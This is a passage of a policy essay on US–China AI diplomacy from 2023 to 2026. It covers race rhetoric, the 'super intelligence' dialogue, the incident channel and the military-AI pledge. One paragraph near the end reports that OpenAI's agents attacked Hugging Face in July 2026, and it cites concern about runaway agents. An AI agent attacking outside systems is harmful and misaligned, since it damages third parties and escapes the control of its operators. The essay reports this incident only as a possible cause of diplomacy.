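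In this plan, the prize is a market in which other countries run American chips and models, rather than a superintelligence that ends the contest. It also contains measures that people worried about loss of control would welcome, including research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and tests of whether the most advanced models could help someone mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But the plan presents these measures as part of winning, and its section on diplomacy directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

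In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how such language affects domestic policy. He calls the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He disputes the three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that being ahead makes a country safer. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. His clearest example is a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, but it didn't become law.

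So race language can matter even if it changes nothing between the United States and China. It gives people who already dislike regulation an argument that sounds patriotic. Abiri thinks this is why it persists, since companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. His evidence on motives is weaker than his evidence on the size of the lead. The defeat of the moratorium also shows that the argument doesn't always work.

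### China's proposals

China's public language has been more consistent. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development. At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

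The proposals combine shared risk with benefit sharing, and they suit China's interests. China can't buy the best American chips, so it would gain from a rule against withholding technology. Offering help to poorer countries also wins China support in the United Nations, where such help is in real demand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an international meeting whose organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent only working-level officials to the meeting.

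Chinese leaders may still mean what they say about risk. But in 2017 they announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a government can talk to other countries about shared dangers while pursuing an advantage for itself.

### Two accounts of one agreement

Direct talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue. The newsletter aisafetychina says in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

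Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

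| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this; uses "AI" throughout |

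Apart from the names, the two texts are almost the same. The American text uses "super intelligence", which is Trump's new term for AI in general, as Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It therefore covers ordinary chatbots too. Anyone who has read about intelligence explosions could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the two governments have set up talks on AI that far exceeds human abilities and have therefore accepted that such AI may be coming. The phrase is no evidence of what either president believes about a fast takeoff. It may even make the subject harder to raise, because an adviser who wants to warn the White House about superintelligence in the older sense will now need another word for it.

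The channel is just as open to interpretation. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for it, or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its agents for a weekend and then regained it, the agreement as published wouldn't oblige anyone to use the channel.

The two governments differed more in how they explained the deal. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the dialogue as a step away from the race, while the Americans described it as something that could continue alongside one. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang says that fairness between the countries means rejecting zero-sum games and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and that on AI they should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. Michael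 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had told reporters in Ireland earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### What November added

On 10 November Bessent raised expectations for Trump's next meeting with Xi, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

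The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent described the main result on AI in a Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said they had agreed that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A moment later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first promise would require someone to approve every target that an AI system picked, while the second would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every later choice to the machines.

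China's published account doesn't mention the pledge. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says only that the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

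Even the narrow version of the pledge would be worth something if both sides kept it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could push states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, especially weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for launching a retaliatory strike as a precedent. The pledge goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, since it isn't confined to nuclear weapons. But it covers how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit how capable either country may make its AI, or how fast.

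It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November exchange that both governments had announced. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have published an account of one. Abiri suggests that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a subject on which a promise could at least require someone to give something up.

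### What the record can show

Every step towards talks since 2023 has come close to a step in the competition.

| Talks | Competition |
|---|---|
| November 2023: Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi agree that experts should meet | October 2023: the United States tightens its controls on chip exports |
| 14 May 2024: officials meet in Geneva | The same day: Biden announces higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, among other goods |
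| November 2024: agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | December 2024: new American controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools |
| May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to hold a dialogue | Around the same time: a White House memo accuses Chinese entities of stealing American AI |
| September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | The same month: Trump repeats that whoever wins with AI wins |
| 19 November 2026: pledge on military AI | 16 November: further American limits on China's access to chips |

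In his memo, Kratsios described "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A president who talks constantly about winning still agreed to a dialogue and a channel, which suggests that race language does not make cooperation impossible. There is less reason to hope that talk of shared risk will replace the race, because on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

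The order of events also does not prove that shared-risk language brought about the talks. Diplomats who have already decided to meet will look for words that both sides can sign, and "common risk" is an obvious choice. The language may therefore be more a result of the decision to talk than a cause of it.

The incidents of 2026 may also have caused part of what happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, too late to have prompted the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in May. But the attack could have led to the alert system, which the United States proposed less than a month after the main reports on the attack came out. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, and that he named runaway agents and non-state groups among them. He also blamed the attack on OpenAI's management and said that laboratories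 could slow down whenever they liked. Less than two weeks before the talks, he had said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Perhaps he meant that one company can slow down and a country can't, but his two statements show that he hasn't adopted either framing.

Trade is even harder to separate out. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September discussion of AI was part of the two countries' economic consultations, and the lead American negotiator was the Treasury secretary. A truce in their tariff war was due to expire on 10 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders' earlier meetings had extended it to 10 January 2027 and produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Both governments wanted the visit to look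 like a success, and a communication channel is easy to announce. The channel is seventh on the Chinese list of eight outcomes.

Companies also had interests at stake. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats, which would help the company without slowing it down. Chipmakers want to sell to China, and developers find the Chinese threat a useful argument against regulation at home. These interests can favour a dialogue and a race at the same time. The record alone doesn't show how much of the September agreement came from these interests, how much from the attack or the trade truce, and how much from the belief that AI endangers everyone.

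The record is better evidence of how far governments will go. In 1946 the American plan would have required each side to give up something it thought vital to its survival, and it failed. None of the American–Chinese agreements on AI since 2023 has required either country to stop building anything. The two governments have accepted the shared-risk description when it required them to give up almost nothing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult.

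Agreements that require little of either side can still lead to further agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and the treaty let both keep their arsenals and continue testing underground.
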